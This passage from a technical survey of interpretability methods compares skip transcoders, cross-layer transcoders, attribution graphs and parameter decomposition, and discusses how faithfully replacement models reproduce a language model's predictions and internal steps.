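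The second result comes from the Mixture of Decoders, a layer proposed by Oldfield and colleagues. A dense hidden layer as wide as the original computes a vector, and a few active units, called experts, each rescale its entries by their own factors. A single expert can therefore have as high a rank as the original layer's output matrix. Oldfield and colleagues trained this layer, plain transcoders and skip transcoders on the same 480 million tokens in four models of 124 million to 3 billion parameters. Their layer raised the prediction loss least at every level of sparsity, even though the skip transcoders had slightly more weights. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues arrived at a closely related design at about the same time in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*.

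This fits the view that low rank limits transcoders and that one linear map shared by all tokens only partly fixes this. But experts are harder to describe than transcoder latents, because what an expert writes depends on thousands of dense hidden values, while a latent always writes the same vector. Unlike latents, experts also have no fixed weights between them.

### What the skip path costs a describer

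In Pythia 160M, the skip path of one layer has $768^2 = 589{,}824$ weights, and the skip paths of all 12 layers have about 7 million in total. The number per layer grows with the square of the residual stream's width. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, which has 62 layers and a residual stream of 5,376 dimensions, the total would be about 1.8 billion.

$S$ is active on every input, so it can't be interpreted by looking at the text that activates it most strongly. Quirke and colleagues report that adding the skip path did not lower interpretability scores, but those scores cover only the latents. A skip transcoder could get a perfect score even if a large part of its output came from a matrix nobody had examined.

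The path does less harm to circuit tracing. Because $S$ is linear, it keeps the weights between latents fixed. Suppose a latent with decoder vector $d_i$ is followed by a layer with skip matrix $S$ and then by a latent with encoder vector $e'_j$. Leaving aside attention and normalisation, the weight between the two latents is

$$e'_j \cdot d_i + e'_j \cdot (S d_i)$$

The second part can cancel the first. In the earlier two-dimensional example, latent 1 had decoder vector (2, 0) and the later latent had encoder vector (0.5, 1), which gave a weight of 1. If a skip matrix between them turns (2, 0) into (0, −1), the path contributes −1 and the total is 0. A researcher who looked only at the two latents would report a connection that has no net effect. With several layers in between, the signal may take or bypass each skip path, so ten layers give 1,024 routes. Multiplying the matrices $(I + S)$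 of those layers adds up all the routes, so the total weight is easy to compute, but the number of routes makes it harder to explain.

There is also a subtler problem with what the latents mean once a linear path is available. For any number $u$,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(u) = u + \mathrm{ReLU}(-u)$$

Suppose a neuron in the original layer is on whenever $u$ is positive. A skip transcoder can copy it perfectly either with a latent that is on in the same places, or by putting $u$ into the skip path and using a latent that is on exactly where the neuron is off. Sparsity favours whichever latent is active less often, so for a neuron that is on for most text, training would tend to produce the reversed version. A correct description of that latent would then list the texts on which the original neuron is off. The "linear part" of a layer therefore depends on how training divides the work between $S$ and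 the latents, and is not determined by the original model alone.

One could try to describe $S$ by splitting it into independent pieces, as with the Jacobian above. Each piece reads one direction and writes one direction, much like a latent without a threshold. For Pythia 160M this gives up to 768 pieces, all of them active on nearly every token, so an L0 of 32 per layer could become 800. Describing $S$ would be manageable if a handful of pieces accounted for most of its effect. That would have to be tested empirically, and Paulo and colleagues left the analysis of the skip path to future work.

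Later papers have mostly used skip transcoders without addressing that question. Quirke and colleagues trained them on two SmolLM2 models, but to study latents that can only be on or off. McDougall and colleagues propose what the skip path should capture, but their evaluations measure how much it helps, not what it contains. The closest thing to evidence comes from the Mixture of Decoders. Oldfield and colleagues found that their layers learned on their own to use one shared expert for a common transformation, a role they compared to that of a skip path. They could also train layers without a shared expert, which performed slightly worse. The common part is therefore useful to the layer but not essential, at least in their design. Whether a description of the layer could also leave it out remains open.

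## Cross-layer transcoders and computations spread over several layers

Researchers hoped the skip path would, among other things, take over passing along what earlier layers have already written. Consecutive MLP layers often add the same information to the residual stream. Transcoders trained separately on each layer then learn a near-copy of the same latent for every layer involved. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) instead learns the latent once and lets it write to several layers.

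### Why one concept takes up many latents

The normalisation step before each layer is a likely cause. *Circuit Tracing* notes that in many models the length of the residual stream grows exponentially from layer to layer. Each layer rescales the stream to a standard length before reading it, so a vector from an early layer makes up a smaller and smaller share of what later layers read. If the length grows by 10 percent per layer, then after ten layers the vector's share has fallen to $1/1.1^{10}$, or 39 percent, of its original value. To keep the share constant, every layer would have to add another 10 percent of the vector's current size, so the model has to keep amplifying whatever it still needs. Heimersheim and Turner, who measured this growth in GPT-2 and other models, conjectured that it lets new information outweigh the old without erasing it.

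Several consecutive MLP layers may also compute a new feature together, as if they were one larger layer. This is called cross-layer superposition. Each layer contributes part of the feature, so a transcoder trained on one layer learns only that layer's part.

McDougall and colleagues encountered the duplicate latents while preparing multi-layer dictionaries for Gemma 3. They first tried joining dictionaries trained on single layers, but got latents in different layers that represented roughly the same concept. They then went through the layers from first to last and, each time they picked a latent, excluded the most similar latents in later layers.

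Copies like these make a model harder to describe. Each needs its own description but adds little new information, and together they lengthen the chain of latents between input and output.

### The equations

The encoder of a CLT is that of an ordinary transcoder. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, latent $i$ of that layer has the activation

$$z_i^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(e_i^{\ell}\cdot x^{\ell}\big)$$

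The decoder is different. The latent has one decoder vector $d_i^{\,\ell\to m}$ for its own layer and another for each later layer $m$. To predict the output $y^m$ of MLP layer $m$, the CLT adds up what all latents in layers 1 to $m$ write there:

$$\hat{y}^{\,m} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{m}\sum_i z_i^{\ell}\,d_i^{\,\ell\to m}$$

A latent's decoder vectors can differ freely between layers, so it may add one vector in its own layer and a different one five layers later, but its activation is the same in every layer.

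Anthropic's researchers trained all layers together to minimise

$$\sum_{m}\lVert y^{m}-\hat{y}^{\,m}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\big(c\,\lVert D_i^{\ell}\rVert\,z_i^{\ell}\big)$$

where $D_i^{\ell}$ is the latent's decoder vectors laid end to end and $c$ is a constant. The first sum makes the CLT match the output of every MLP layer, not just the model's final prediction. In the second, the function tanh rises almost in a straight line near zero and then levels off at 1. A latent that is clearly on therefore costs about $\lambda$ however large its activation is, which is closer to counting active latents than the L1 penalty was.

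The penalty also explains why training merges copies. Suppose a latent writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers. Concatenated, the nine vectors have length $\sqrt{9} = 3$, so the latent's penalty is at most three times what it would be if it wrote to only one layer. Nine separate latents with the same activation, each writing to one layer, would together incur nine times the one-layer penalty. For the same reason, the penalty can favor a CLT that skips intermediate steps of the original model.

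### How large a CLT gets

Anthropic's small research model has 18 layers, but the first has no MLP, which leaves 17. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) latent in the first of these has 17 decoder vectors and a latent in the last has one, so the average is 9. A latent in a per-layer transcoder has one. Counting the encoder vector, a CLT latent has 10 vectors on average and a per-layer latent has two, a ratio of 5. For a model with $L$ MLP layers the ratio is $(L+3)/4$, or about 16 for the 62 layers of the largest Gemma 3 model. If every layer has the same number of latents, the total number of CLT weights grows roughly with the square of the number of layers.

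The CLTs had between 300,000 and 10 million latents over all layers for the 18-layer model, and between 300,000 and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic offered to the public. Few of these latents are active at once. For the largest CLTs, L0 over all layers was 88 for the 18-layer model (about five latents per layer) and 235 for Haiku.

Anthropic's researchers also estimated how long it would take to train CLTs for Google's Gemma 2 models. A CLT with 2 million latents for the 2-billion-parameter model would take about 210 hours on a single H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia. One with 5 million latents for the 9-billion-parameter model would take about 3,844 hours, partly because that estimate assumes three times as much training text.

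Memory is a problem for CLTs even when the model is small. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source training library and a CLT trained with it on Llama 3.2 1B, with 65,536 latents in each of 16 layers. The model's residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, so the CLT has about 20 billion weights, compared with a little over 1 billion in Llama itself. Training took 17 hours on eight H100s. The recorded activations for 300 million tokens would have filled about 20 terabytes, but compression reduced this to about 4 terabytes.

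Most of that arithmetic is avoidable because inactive latents write nothing. According to McDougall and colleagues, if software looks up only the decoder vectors of active latents, the computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. But all the weights must still fit in memory, and their number grows with the square of the number of layers. Google DeepMind released CLTs only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For the larger models, the multi-layer dictionaries cover only four layers.

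### From a CLT to an attribution graph

Researchers mainly use CLTs to draw attribution graphs. An attribution graph shows, for one prompt, which latents contributed to which others and to the predicted token.

The replacement model uses the CLT's output in place of every MLP layer's output. This model alone is a poor basis for explaining a particular prediction, since even with the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, it matched the original's most likely next token on only about half of the test prompts. *Circuit Tracing* therefore describes a local replacement model, which researchers build anew for each prompt. They run the original model, record its attention patterns and normalisation factors, and hold both at those values. They also record the CLT's error at each layer and token position and add it back as a constant. The result matches the original exactly on that prompt. The construction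 guarantees this match however bad the CLT is, so it is no evidence that the CLT works in the same way as the model.

With attention and normalisation frozen, everything between one latent and the next is linear. The edge from a latent $s$ in layer $\ell_s$ to a latent $t$ in layer $\ell_t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = z_s\sum_{\ell_s\le \ell<\ell_t} d_s^{\,\ell}\cdot J_{\ell}\,e_t$$

where $J_\ell$ adds up all the routes from layer $\ell$ to the later latent, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The edges into a latent add up to the number that JumpReLU compares with the latent's threshold.

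Suppose the two latents are at the same position, and leave out attention and normalisation, so that $J_\ell$ changes nothing. Suppose also that a latent in layer 1 has decoder vectors (1, 0), (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0) for layers 1, 2 and 3. A latent in layer 4 with encoder vector (0.5, 1) reads their sum, (2, 0), so the weight between the two is 1. A latent in layer 3 with the same encoder vector reads the stream before layer 3's output is added, so it gets only (1.5, 0) and the weight is 0.75.

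Besides active latents, the graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the likely output tokens and the errors that the researchers added back. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path cannot be traced back past them. Anthropic's researchers gave Haiku a request, written in scrambled capitals, for malware, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace where the latents involved in the refusal got their input.

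Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node to add up to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of these rescaled edges, $A^2$ gives the strength of all two-step paths, $A^3$ that of all three-step paths, and so on. The total influence of one node on another is therefore

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

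By default, pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80 percent of the influence on the output, then drops weak edges. This typically leaves one in ten nodes and about one in 500 edges. For a prompt asking for the acronym of "The International Advanced Security Group", 55 nodes remained.

The 18-layer model completes a similar prompt, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", with "DAG". In the graph for this prompt, three main paths start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", pass through latents that promote the right initial in the right place, and meet at latents that promote "DAG". Three latents respond to "Digital", each in different letter cases and contexts, since a CLT removes copies across layers but doesn't prevent feature splitting. The researchers merged these three by hand because only the initial D matters here.

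### Shorter paths and fewer errors

Three measures describe how readable and how complete a graph is before pruning. Average path length is the number of steps from the prompt's tokens to the output, weighted by influence. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to tokens rather than error nodes. If the output gets 60 percent of its input from one latent and 40 percent from an error node, and the latent gets half of its input from a token and half from another error node, the replacement score is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The completeness score is more lenient because it averages the error-free share of each node's direct input, weighted by the node's influence. In this example it is (1 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5)/1.6 = 0.56.

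*Circuit Tracing* illustrates the difference between the two designs with graphs for example prompts, using dictionaries of 10 million latents for the 18-layer model:

| Measure | Prompt | CLT | Per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average path length | "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Replacement score | "Examiner interviews are available via" | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Completeness score | "Examiner interviews are available via" | 0.80 | 0.78 |

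Completeness is nearly the same, so the CLT explains each node's direct input only slightly better. Shorter paths could account for much of the gap in replacement score. If 79 percent of every node's input were free of error, a path of two steps would preserve $0.79^2$, or 62 percent, and a path of four steps would preserve 39 percent. This is only a rough check, since the path lengths come from a different prompt. Across 260 prompts, the researchers found that switching from per-layer transcoders to CLTs improved the scores more than any other change of method. But the two designs had the same number of latents, so the CLT had about five times as many weights.

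### Copenhagen and Denmark

The Zagreb prompt is an analogy whose answer is "Denmark". In the graph from per-layer transcoders, one seven-step path consists entirely of Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) replaces this chain with latents in layer 1 that write directly to the later layers.

This is much easier to read and makes tracing more robust. If one of the per-layer transcoders had failed to learn a Copenhagen latent, the chain would have had a gap, and a researcher working back from the output might not have been able to trace past it.

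Unlike the CLT graph, the per-layer graph also shows some Copenhagen latents activating a Denmark latent, after which Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforce each other from layer to layer. The CLT's Copenhagen latents can't take part in such a loop. Their activations are fixed in layer 1, before any Denmark latent in a later layer is active, so later activity can't change how much they write.

If the original model does have this feedback, the CLT reaches "Denmark" by different steps than the model does. The per-layer graph doesn't prove that the model has the feedback, because that graph also describes a substitute for the model. Only interventions on the original model could show whether it does. Still, the example shows that the same property that makes CLT graphs short can also remove real steps, and a reader couldn't tell from the short graph that anything was missing.

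### How attention patterns form

Because attention patterns are frozen, both kinds of graph show what information an attention head moved from one position to another, but not why the head attended to the first position.

Haiku continues the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the predicted one, but it omits the interesting step, which is that attention heads can find the earlier "Sally" because it follows "Aunt". Earlier work on small models without MLP layers had already explained that step.

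The gap is worse where nobody can guess the mechanism. Anthropic's researchers asked Haiku what year World War II ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traces the answer "B" to a latent that fires on tokens after "(B)", which does not explain how the model picked 1945. The researchers then found three latents that seem to fire on the correct option in multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these latents matter. They could only conjecture how the model uses them to direct its attention, and they write that the graphs are "essentially useless" in many such cases.

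The graphs also omit inactive latents, even when their inactivity matters. Haiku has latents for being unable to answer a question, and latents for familiar names suppress them. A graph for a question about Michael Jordan would not normally include the suppressed latents. The researchers found them by comparing that question with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

### Whether the extra decoders are worth their cost

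A CLT latent is much larger than a per-layer one, so a fair comparison gives both kinds of transcoder the same computational resources. On that basis, Anthropic's researchers found CLTs better on some measures and about equal on others. A CLT needs far fewer latents for the same performance, which makes up for the greater resources each one requires.

Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind later tested this publicly. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues trained both designs on GPT-2 small with roughly equal numbers of weights, which allowed 131,072 latents per layer for the per-layer transcoders but only 32,768 for the CLTs. The CLTs generally had higher replacement scores at the same L0, and they also did better on Llama 3.2 1B, but the per-layer transcoders were "not dramatically worse". The sizes may matter more than the scores for anyone who wants to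 describe every latent, because the GPT-2 small CLT has about 390,000 latents and the per-layer set has about 1.6 million.

The project also tried to get the benefit of a CLT with fewer resources by using a skip path. Like a CLT's extra decoder vectors, a skip path carries what a latent writes into the outputs of later layers. But all latents share one skip matrix per layer, while a CLT gives each latent its own vector for each layer. On GPT-2, the skip path again lowered reconstruction error, but it generally lowered replacement scores too. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the skip path also passes on and amplifies the errors of earlier layers. On Llama, the skip path helped, though less than a CLT did. These results make it doubtful that CLTs do well merely because they carry information forward linearly, and the project lists the reason as an open question.

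Another variant, the incremental CLT, uses fewer weights because all latents that write to a layer share that layer's decoder. It did no better than per-layer transcoders with the same number of weights, but with a skip path it performed almost as well as a full CLT. Much of a CLT's decoder may therefore be redundant.

The least favourable evidence comes from image models. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, worked with CLIP, a model that can classify an image by matching it to written labels. Its image half is a 12-layer transformer that splits a picture into patches and adds one summary token, from which it reads off the result. They replaced all 12 MLP layers, either for every token or for the summary token alone, and measured the percentage of images that the model classified correctly:

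| Image set | Original model | Every token: per-layer | Every token: CLT | Summary token: per-layer | Summary token: CLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.65 | 53.89 | 51.12 | 61.40 | 61.74 |
| COCO | 43.12 | 39.54 | 39.12 | 43.22 | 43.36 |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.42 | 70.10 | 68.90 | 80.46 | 80.86 |

The two designs perform similarly. The CLT does slightly better on the summary token and slightly worse when every token is replaced. In a version of the model with smaller patches, the CLT rebuilt each layer's output for patches mostly from that layer's own latents, so the cross-layer decoders contributed little, but for the summary token it used latents from many layers. This may explain the results, since a CLT may help more when more of the computation is spread over layers. Classification accuracy also doesn't measure the main advantage that *Circuit Tracing* claims for CLTs, which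 is shorter graphs.

By contrast, *Circuit Tracing in Autoregressive Protein Language Models* reports that CLTs substantially outperformed per-layer transcoders at generating proteins and at predicting how well protein variants work. Protein models process sequences of amino acids much as language models process text.

The computing power that CLTs require has often determined whether researchers use them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, calls CLTs "extremely expensive". *Chessformer* (2026) trained a CLT on only two layers of its chess model, partly because computing power was limited. Lin (2025) announced a public website for drawing attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*. The website initially used per-layer transcoders that Google had already released, and support for CLTs came later. Hanna and Ameisen also used per-layer transcoders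 for their Qwen-3 study, which they describe as the largest of its kind on open models.

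## How closely the model behaves the same after substitution

A transcoder's latents explain a model's predictions only if the model still makes much the same predictions when transcoders replace its MLPs. Published figures for agreement with the original model range from 50 percent to almost 99 percent. Much of the gap comes from differences in what researchers measured, which prompts they used, and how they carried out the substitution.

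### Four measures

Explained variance is one minus the fraction of variance unexplained, the measure that McDougall and colleagues used for skip transcoders:

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{y}-y\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y-\bar{y}\rVert^2}$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the transcoder's output, $y$ is the layer's output and $\bar{y}$ is the layer's average output. Some papers instead divide the length of the error by the length of the output, which can give a very different impression. Suppose a layer's output has a mean squared length of 1, and three quarters of that comes from a constant vector that the layer adds on every token, leaving a variance of 0.25. An error of length 0.3 has a squared length of 0.09, which is 9 percent of the mean squared length but 36 percent of the variance. The error ratio is then 0.3, while the explained variance is only 0.64.

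Both numbers weight all directions equally, but later layers may depend heavily on some directions and very little on others. Researchers therefore also run the whole model with the transcoder in place and look at its predictions. The most common measure is the rise in cross-entropy loss, which the earlier comparisons of skip transcoders used. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the token that comes next. If the loss rises by 0.3, the geometric mean of that probability falls by about 26 percent.

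Small rises in loss can matter more than they seem to. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) compares such rises with the original model's progress during training. The model finished training with a loss of 2.71. Its loss was 0.13 higher than that after 27 percent of its training compute, and 0.31 higher after 8 percent. A substitution that raises the loss by 0.31 therefore leaves a model that predicts no better than the original did after 8 percent of its training compute.

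The loss can also stay the same while individual predictions change, if some get better and others get worse. Two further measures avoid this by comparing the models' outputs directly. Top-token match is the share of positions where both models have the same most likely next token. KL divergence compares the full probabilities, $p$ for the original and $q$ for the replacement, over all tokens $t$:

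$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,q)=\sum_t p(t)\ln\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

Substitution can change the model's top token with little KL divergence, or keep the same top token with much more. If the original model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and the replacement gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the top token changes, but the KL divergence is 0.02. If the original gives two tokens 0.95 and 0.05 and the replacement gives them 0.7 and 0.3, the top token stays the same, but the KL divergence is 0.20, about nine times as high before rounding.

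### What the later layers receive

The same transcoders can score well or badly depending on the test protocol. The mildest test replaces one MLP layer and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. If researchers replace all the MLP layers, they must decide what each transcoder takes as input. They can use the residual stream recorded from the original model, so that errors in one layer don't affect which latents are active in the next. They can instead run the replacement model by itself, so that each transcoder's input contains the errors of all the transcoders before it. They can also add each transcoder's error back, as in the local replacement models behind attribution graphs, which makes the result match the original model by construction.

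A simple calculation shows why passing errors on makes such a difference. Suppose each transcoder adds a new error of size $e$, measured as a share of the residual stream's length, and each layer multiplies the error it receives by $g$. If all the errors point the same way, the total after $L$ layers is

$$e\,(1+g+g^2+\dots+g^{L-1})$$

With 17 layers and an error of 2 percent per layer, the total error is 17 percent for $g=0.9$, 34 percent for $g=1$ and 81 percent for $g=1.1$. Errors in unrelated directions would partly cancel, and the total for $g=1$ would be only about 8 percent. So whether a 2 percent error is harmless depends mostly on how much later layers shrink or amplify it.

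Another reason to expect errors to grow is that researchers usually train transcoders on inputs from the original model, so a residual stream containing errors from earlier layers is unlike the training data. *Circuit Tracing* makes this point about its own replacement model.

Bushnaq and colleagues trained per-layer transcoders for a four-layer model, one layer at a time. Replacing a single MLP layer raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 on average, depending on the number of active latents. Replacing all four at once raised it by 0.56 to 0.99. Four times the single-layer rise would be 0.52 to 0.76, so the combined rise was a bit more than the sum of the separate ones, even with so few layers.

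### Anthropic's 50 percent

*Circuit Tracing* reports output agreement under the strictest of these protocols. Anthropic's researchers replaced every MLP layer of the 18-layer model, let the errors pass from layer to layer, ran attention as usual and added nothing back. They also chose hard prompts. From a random sample of public text, they kept only positions where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with a probability below 80 percent, to filter out "boring" tokens. The largest CLT matched the original model at about 50 percent of these positions. The match rate rose with CLT size and was higher than for per-layer transcoders.

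The unaided replacement model's prediction matches the original model's half the time at hard positions, which is far above chance for a choice among thousands of tokens. The rate would almost certainly be higher on ordinary text, which includes many easy tokens, but the hard positions are the ones people most want to explain.

For the largest CLTs, the fit to the layers' outputs was as follows:

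| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| Normalised reconstruction error, averaged over layers | about 11.5% | 21.7% |
| L0 over all layers | 88 | 235 |

If these are squared errors, as in the training objective, the missing part of a layer's output is on average about 34 percent as long as the output in the 18-layer model and 47 percent in Haiku. Both figures are much larger than the 2 percent in the calculation above, but they aren't directly comparable to it because the 2 percent was a share of the whole residual stream.

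The paper defines L0 only as the average number of latents active "per input token". Elsewhere it describes the replacement model as having on the order of a hundred active latents per token position, which fits an L0 of 88 as the total across layers rather than a count per layer.

This leaves about five active latents per layer, compared with 32 in a per-layer transcoder, but the CLT's latents also write to later layers. If the active latents are spread evenly over the 17 layers, an average MLP output sums contributions from about 47 of them. The CLT is still very sparse, but the number of latents contributing to a layer's output is closer to an ordinary transcoder's than the per-layer count suggests.

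### A rival that splits up the weights

A transcoder is a new layer with new weights. Bushnaq and colleagues, several of whom work at the interpretability company Goodfire, instead took apart the weights that the model already has. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition or VPD, writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W\approx\sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Each piece, called a subcomponent, reads one direction $v_c$ and writes one direction $u_c$. It resembles a transcoder latent but has no nonlinearity of its own. The model's original nonlinearities stay in place.

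A second network estimates how necessary each subcomponent is on each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training pushes these estimates down, so that few subcomponents count as necessary. It also pushes the model to keep its predictions when the unnecessary subcomponents are wholly or partly switched off, in any combination. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the researchers sampled some at random and used an optimiser to run an "adversarial" search for others that damage the predictions as much as possible.

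They tested VPD on the four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model used in the figures above. They decomposed all 24 weight matrices in its attention and MLP layers. The only matrices they left out were those that turn tokens into vectors and back. An average of 205 subcomponents across the whole model had an importance above zero on each token.

To compare VPD with transcoders, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers at once with per-layer transcoders, CLTs or VPD subcomponents. A subcomponent belongs to one matrix, a per-layer latent to one layer and a CLT latent to several layers, so no single count of active units compares them fairly. The researchers therefore measured sparsity by active units per module, active units contributing to each MLP output, and total active parameters. On all three measures, VPD raised the loss less than either kind of transcoder at the same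 sparsity.

But the methods had different goals in training. The transcoders learned to match each MLP layer's output, as they usually do, while VPD learned to preserve the model's final predictions, which is much closer to what the test measured. In an appendix, Bushnaq and colleagues retrained the transcoders to preserve the final predictions too. They did this once with inputs from the original model and once with inputs that carry earlier errors, then tested each version both ways. These are the rises in loss for per-layer transcoders and VPD:

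| | Tested on original inputs | Tested on inputs with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original inputs | as low as 0.18 | about 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on inputs with earlier errors | about 1.6 to 2.2 | as low as 0.32 |
| VPD | about 0.32 to 0.42 | about 0.32 to 0.42 |

VPD's lead disappears when transcoders are tested the way they were trained. With 16 active latents per layer, transcoders trained and tested on original inputs raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. So the first comparison mostly showed the benefit of training on the final predictions, and doesn't establish that pieces of the original weights are a sparser description than transcoder latents.

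VPD is still more stable than the transcoders. The transcoders did much worse when the test inputs differed from the training inputs, and CLTs showed the same pattern. A transcoder trained on inputs that contain errors can learn to correct those particular errors, and the corrections do harm when the errors are absent. VPD is less able to learn such corrections because its pieces add up to the original weights and its training already switches off many different combinations of those pieces. So for transcoders trained on final predictions, a small rise in loss is evidence only about how they behave under the protocol that produced it.

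### Qwen-3, a chess player and an image generator

Other researchers have applied transcoders to quite different models. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, traced how Qwen-3 models store and look up facts about a user. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied Leela Chess Zero, which plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, studied FLUX.1 schnell, an open model that generates images from text.

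| Model | What the researchers replaced | Errors added back? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 with 0.6, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters | every MLP layer | not stated | same top token on 98.7, 97.3, 97.3 and 98.7% of prompts |
| Chess transformer | nothing; they compared each transcoder's output with its layer's | no | explained variance above 0.6 and error ratio below 0.3 in every layer |
| Image generator | 32 MLP layers at once | no | cosine similarity of 0.784 between final outputs |
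| Image generator | the same 32 layers, at one drawing step, with attention and normalisation frozen | yes | cosine similarity of 0.985 to 1.000 |

The chess result measures each layer separately. The model has 15 layers and treats each of the 64 squares as a token, and each transcoder has 30 active latents per square. An explained variance above 0.6 means that a transcoder may miss up to 40 percent of the variance in its layer's output. The figures also don't show which moves the model would choose with all its layers replaced. This limitation matters less for the paper's own experiments, because Lin and colleagues tested latents by adding or subtracting their vectors in the original model.

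Mazur and colleagues tested substitution directly in the image generator, which turns noise into an image in four steps. Its early blocks have separate MLP layers for the text of the prompt and for the image, and they replaced both with transcoders in the first 16 of its 57 blocks, at all four steps. On 512 prompts, the final outputs, compared before conversion to pixels, had a cosine similarity of 0.784 to the original model's. Two vectors of equal length with that similarity differ by a vector about 66 percent as long as either of them. Even so, the pictures kept their composition and the placement of objects, and differed mainly in textures and other fine details. Replacing the MLP layers in the other 41 blocks as well would probably have made the outputs less similar.

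The last row of the table shows that compounding can make a replacement look slightly wrong even when it differs from the original only by rounding. The similarity was 1.0000 when Mazur and colleagues made the substitution at the last step, but it fell to 0.985 when they made it at the first step, because three more passes through the original model amplified the rounding differences.

### Why 98.7 percent and 50 percent can both be accurate

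Mao and colleagues checked one position per prompt, just after a fixed opening that forces the model to give its answer next. In one of their three tasks, the model chooses among four commands: add, update, delete or do nothing. They used 50 prompts per task, or 150 for each model size. A match rate of 98.7 percent is two misses in 150, and 97.3 percent is four, so the differences between sizes mean very little.

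A replacement model with poor transcoders can still match the original's top token on most easy prompts, and the same model can score much lower on harder ones. Suppose substitution shifts the gap between the log-probabilities of the original's top two tokens by a normally distributed amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. If the original gives those tokens 99 and 1 percent, the gap is $\ln 99$, or about 4.6, and the top token stays ahead of the second 98.9 percent of the time. If the original gives them 40 and 25 percent, the gap is only 0.47, and the top token stays ahead 59 percent of the time. Other plausible tokens would lower the match rate further.

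The KL divergences suggest that this explanation is incomplete. In the example with 99 and 1 percent, a shift of 2 in either direction gives a KL divergence of about 0.01 or 0.04, but Mao and colleagues measured averages of only 0.0004 to 0.0026. Either the Qwen-3 transcoders disturb these predictions much less than in the example, or the researchers added the errors back. They add them back when they build attribution graphs, but they don't say whether they also did so in the agreement test. If they did, the few mismatches could come from rounding, as in the image generator, and the test would not measure the quality of the transcoders.

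The results for the 0.6- and 14-billion-parameter models fit that reading. Their transcoders were sparser than those of the other two models, which should make their errors larger, yet these two models matched the original slightly more often. With so few misses, the difference could also be chance.

Whether the test included error terms affects one of the paper's conclusions. Mao and colleagues found latents in the smallest model that help it choose a command, but none with a detectable effect on extracting or recalling a fact. They cite the 98.7 percent match to rule out poor transcoders as the reason they found none. If the test included error terms, the match can't rule this out, because the error terms could contain the missing latents. Without error terms the argument is stronger, but it still rests on 150 positions where the right kind of answer was already settled.

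## When the replacement reaches the same output by different steps

A replacement model could match the original's output on every prompt and still compute it by different steps, just as two programs can sort the same list with different algorithms. A replacement is mechanistically faithful if its intermediate steps also match the original's.

Training can't guarantee that a transcoder uses the same steps as its MLP layer, because it compares the two only on recorded text. Suppose the layer responds to property A, and A always occurs together with property B in the training text. A latent that responds to B instead has no training error, but it fails on text that has B without A, and so does any explanation based on it. *Circuit Tracing* also notes that even a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) that reconstructed its training data perfectly might have learned a different function.

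The problem is less serious for SAEs. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, attributes this to what each method models. An SAE models a representation, which is an existing vector. If its latents have clear meanings and add up to that vector, they describe it correctly, even if other directions would make the model's computation easier to follow. In the example above, an SAE might merge A and B into one latent, which is clumsy but still true of the text. A transcoder models a computation, so a description of one of its latents is also a claim, possibly false, about what causes the layer's output.

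A per-layer transcoder can differ only to a limited extent from the steps of the MLP it replaces, because it has to reproduce each layer's output with a single nonlinearity. Similarly, two sorting programs with the same memory contents after every step are probably running the same algorithm. However, Olah built a toy model to show that a transcoder can still go wrong within one layer.

### A transcoder that memorises

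The layer in the toy model takes the absolute value of each entry of its input, which two ReLU neurons per entry can do exactly:

$$y_i = |x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Each entry of the input is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such inputs learns almost exactly these neurons. Olah then replaced some of the inputs with copies of a single point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$. The layer treats $p$ like any other input. But when $p$ made up only 5 percent of the data, the transcoder learned an extra latent that fires on $p$ and writes $p$:

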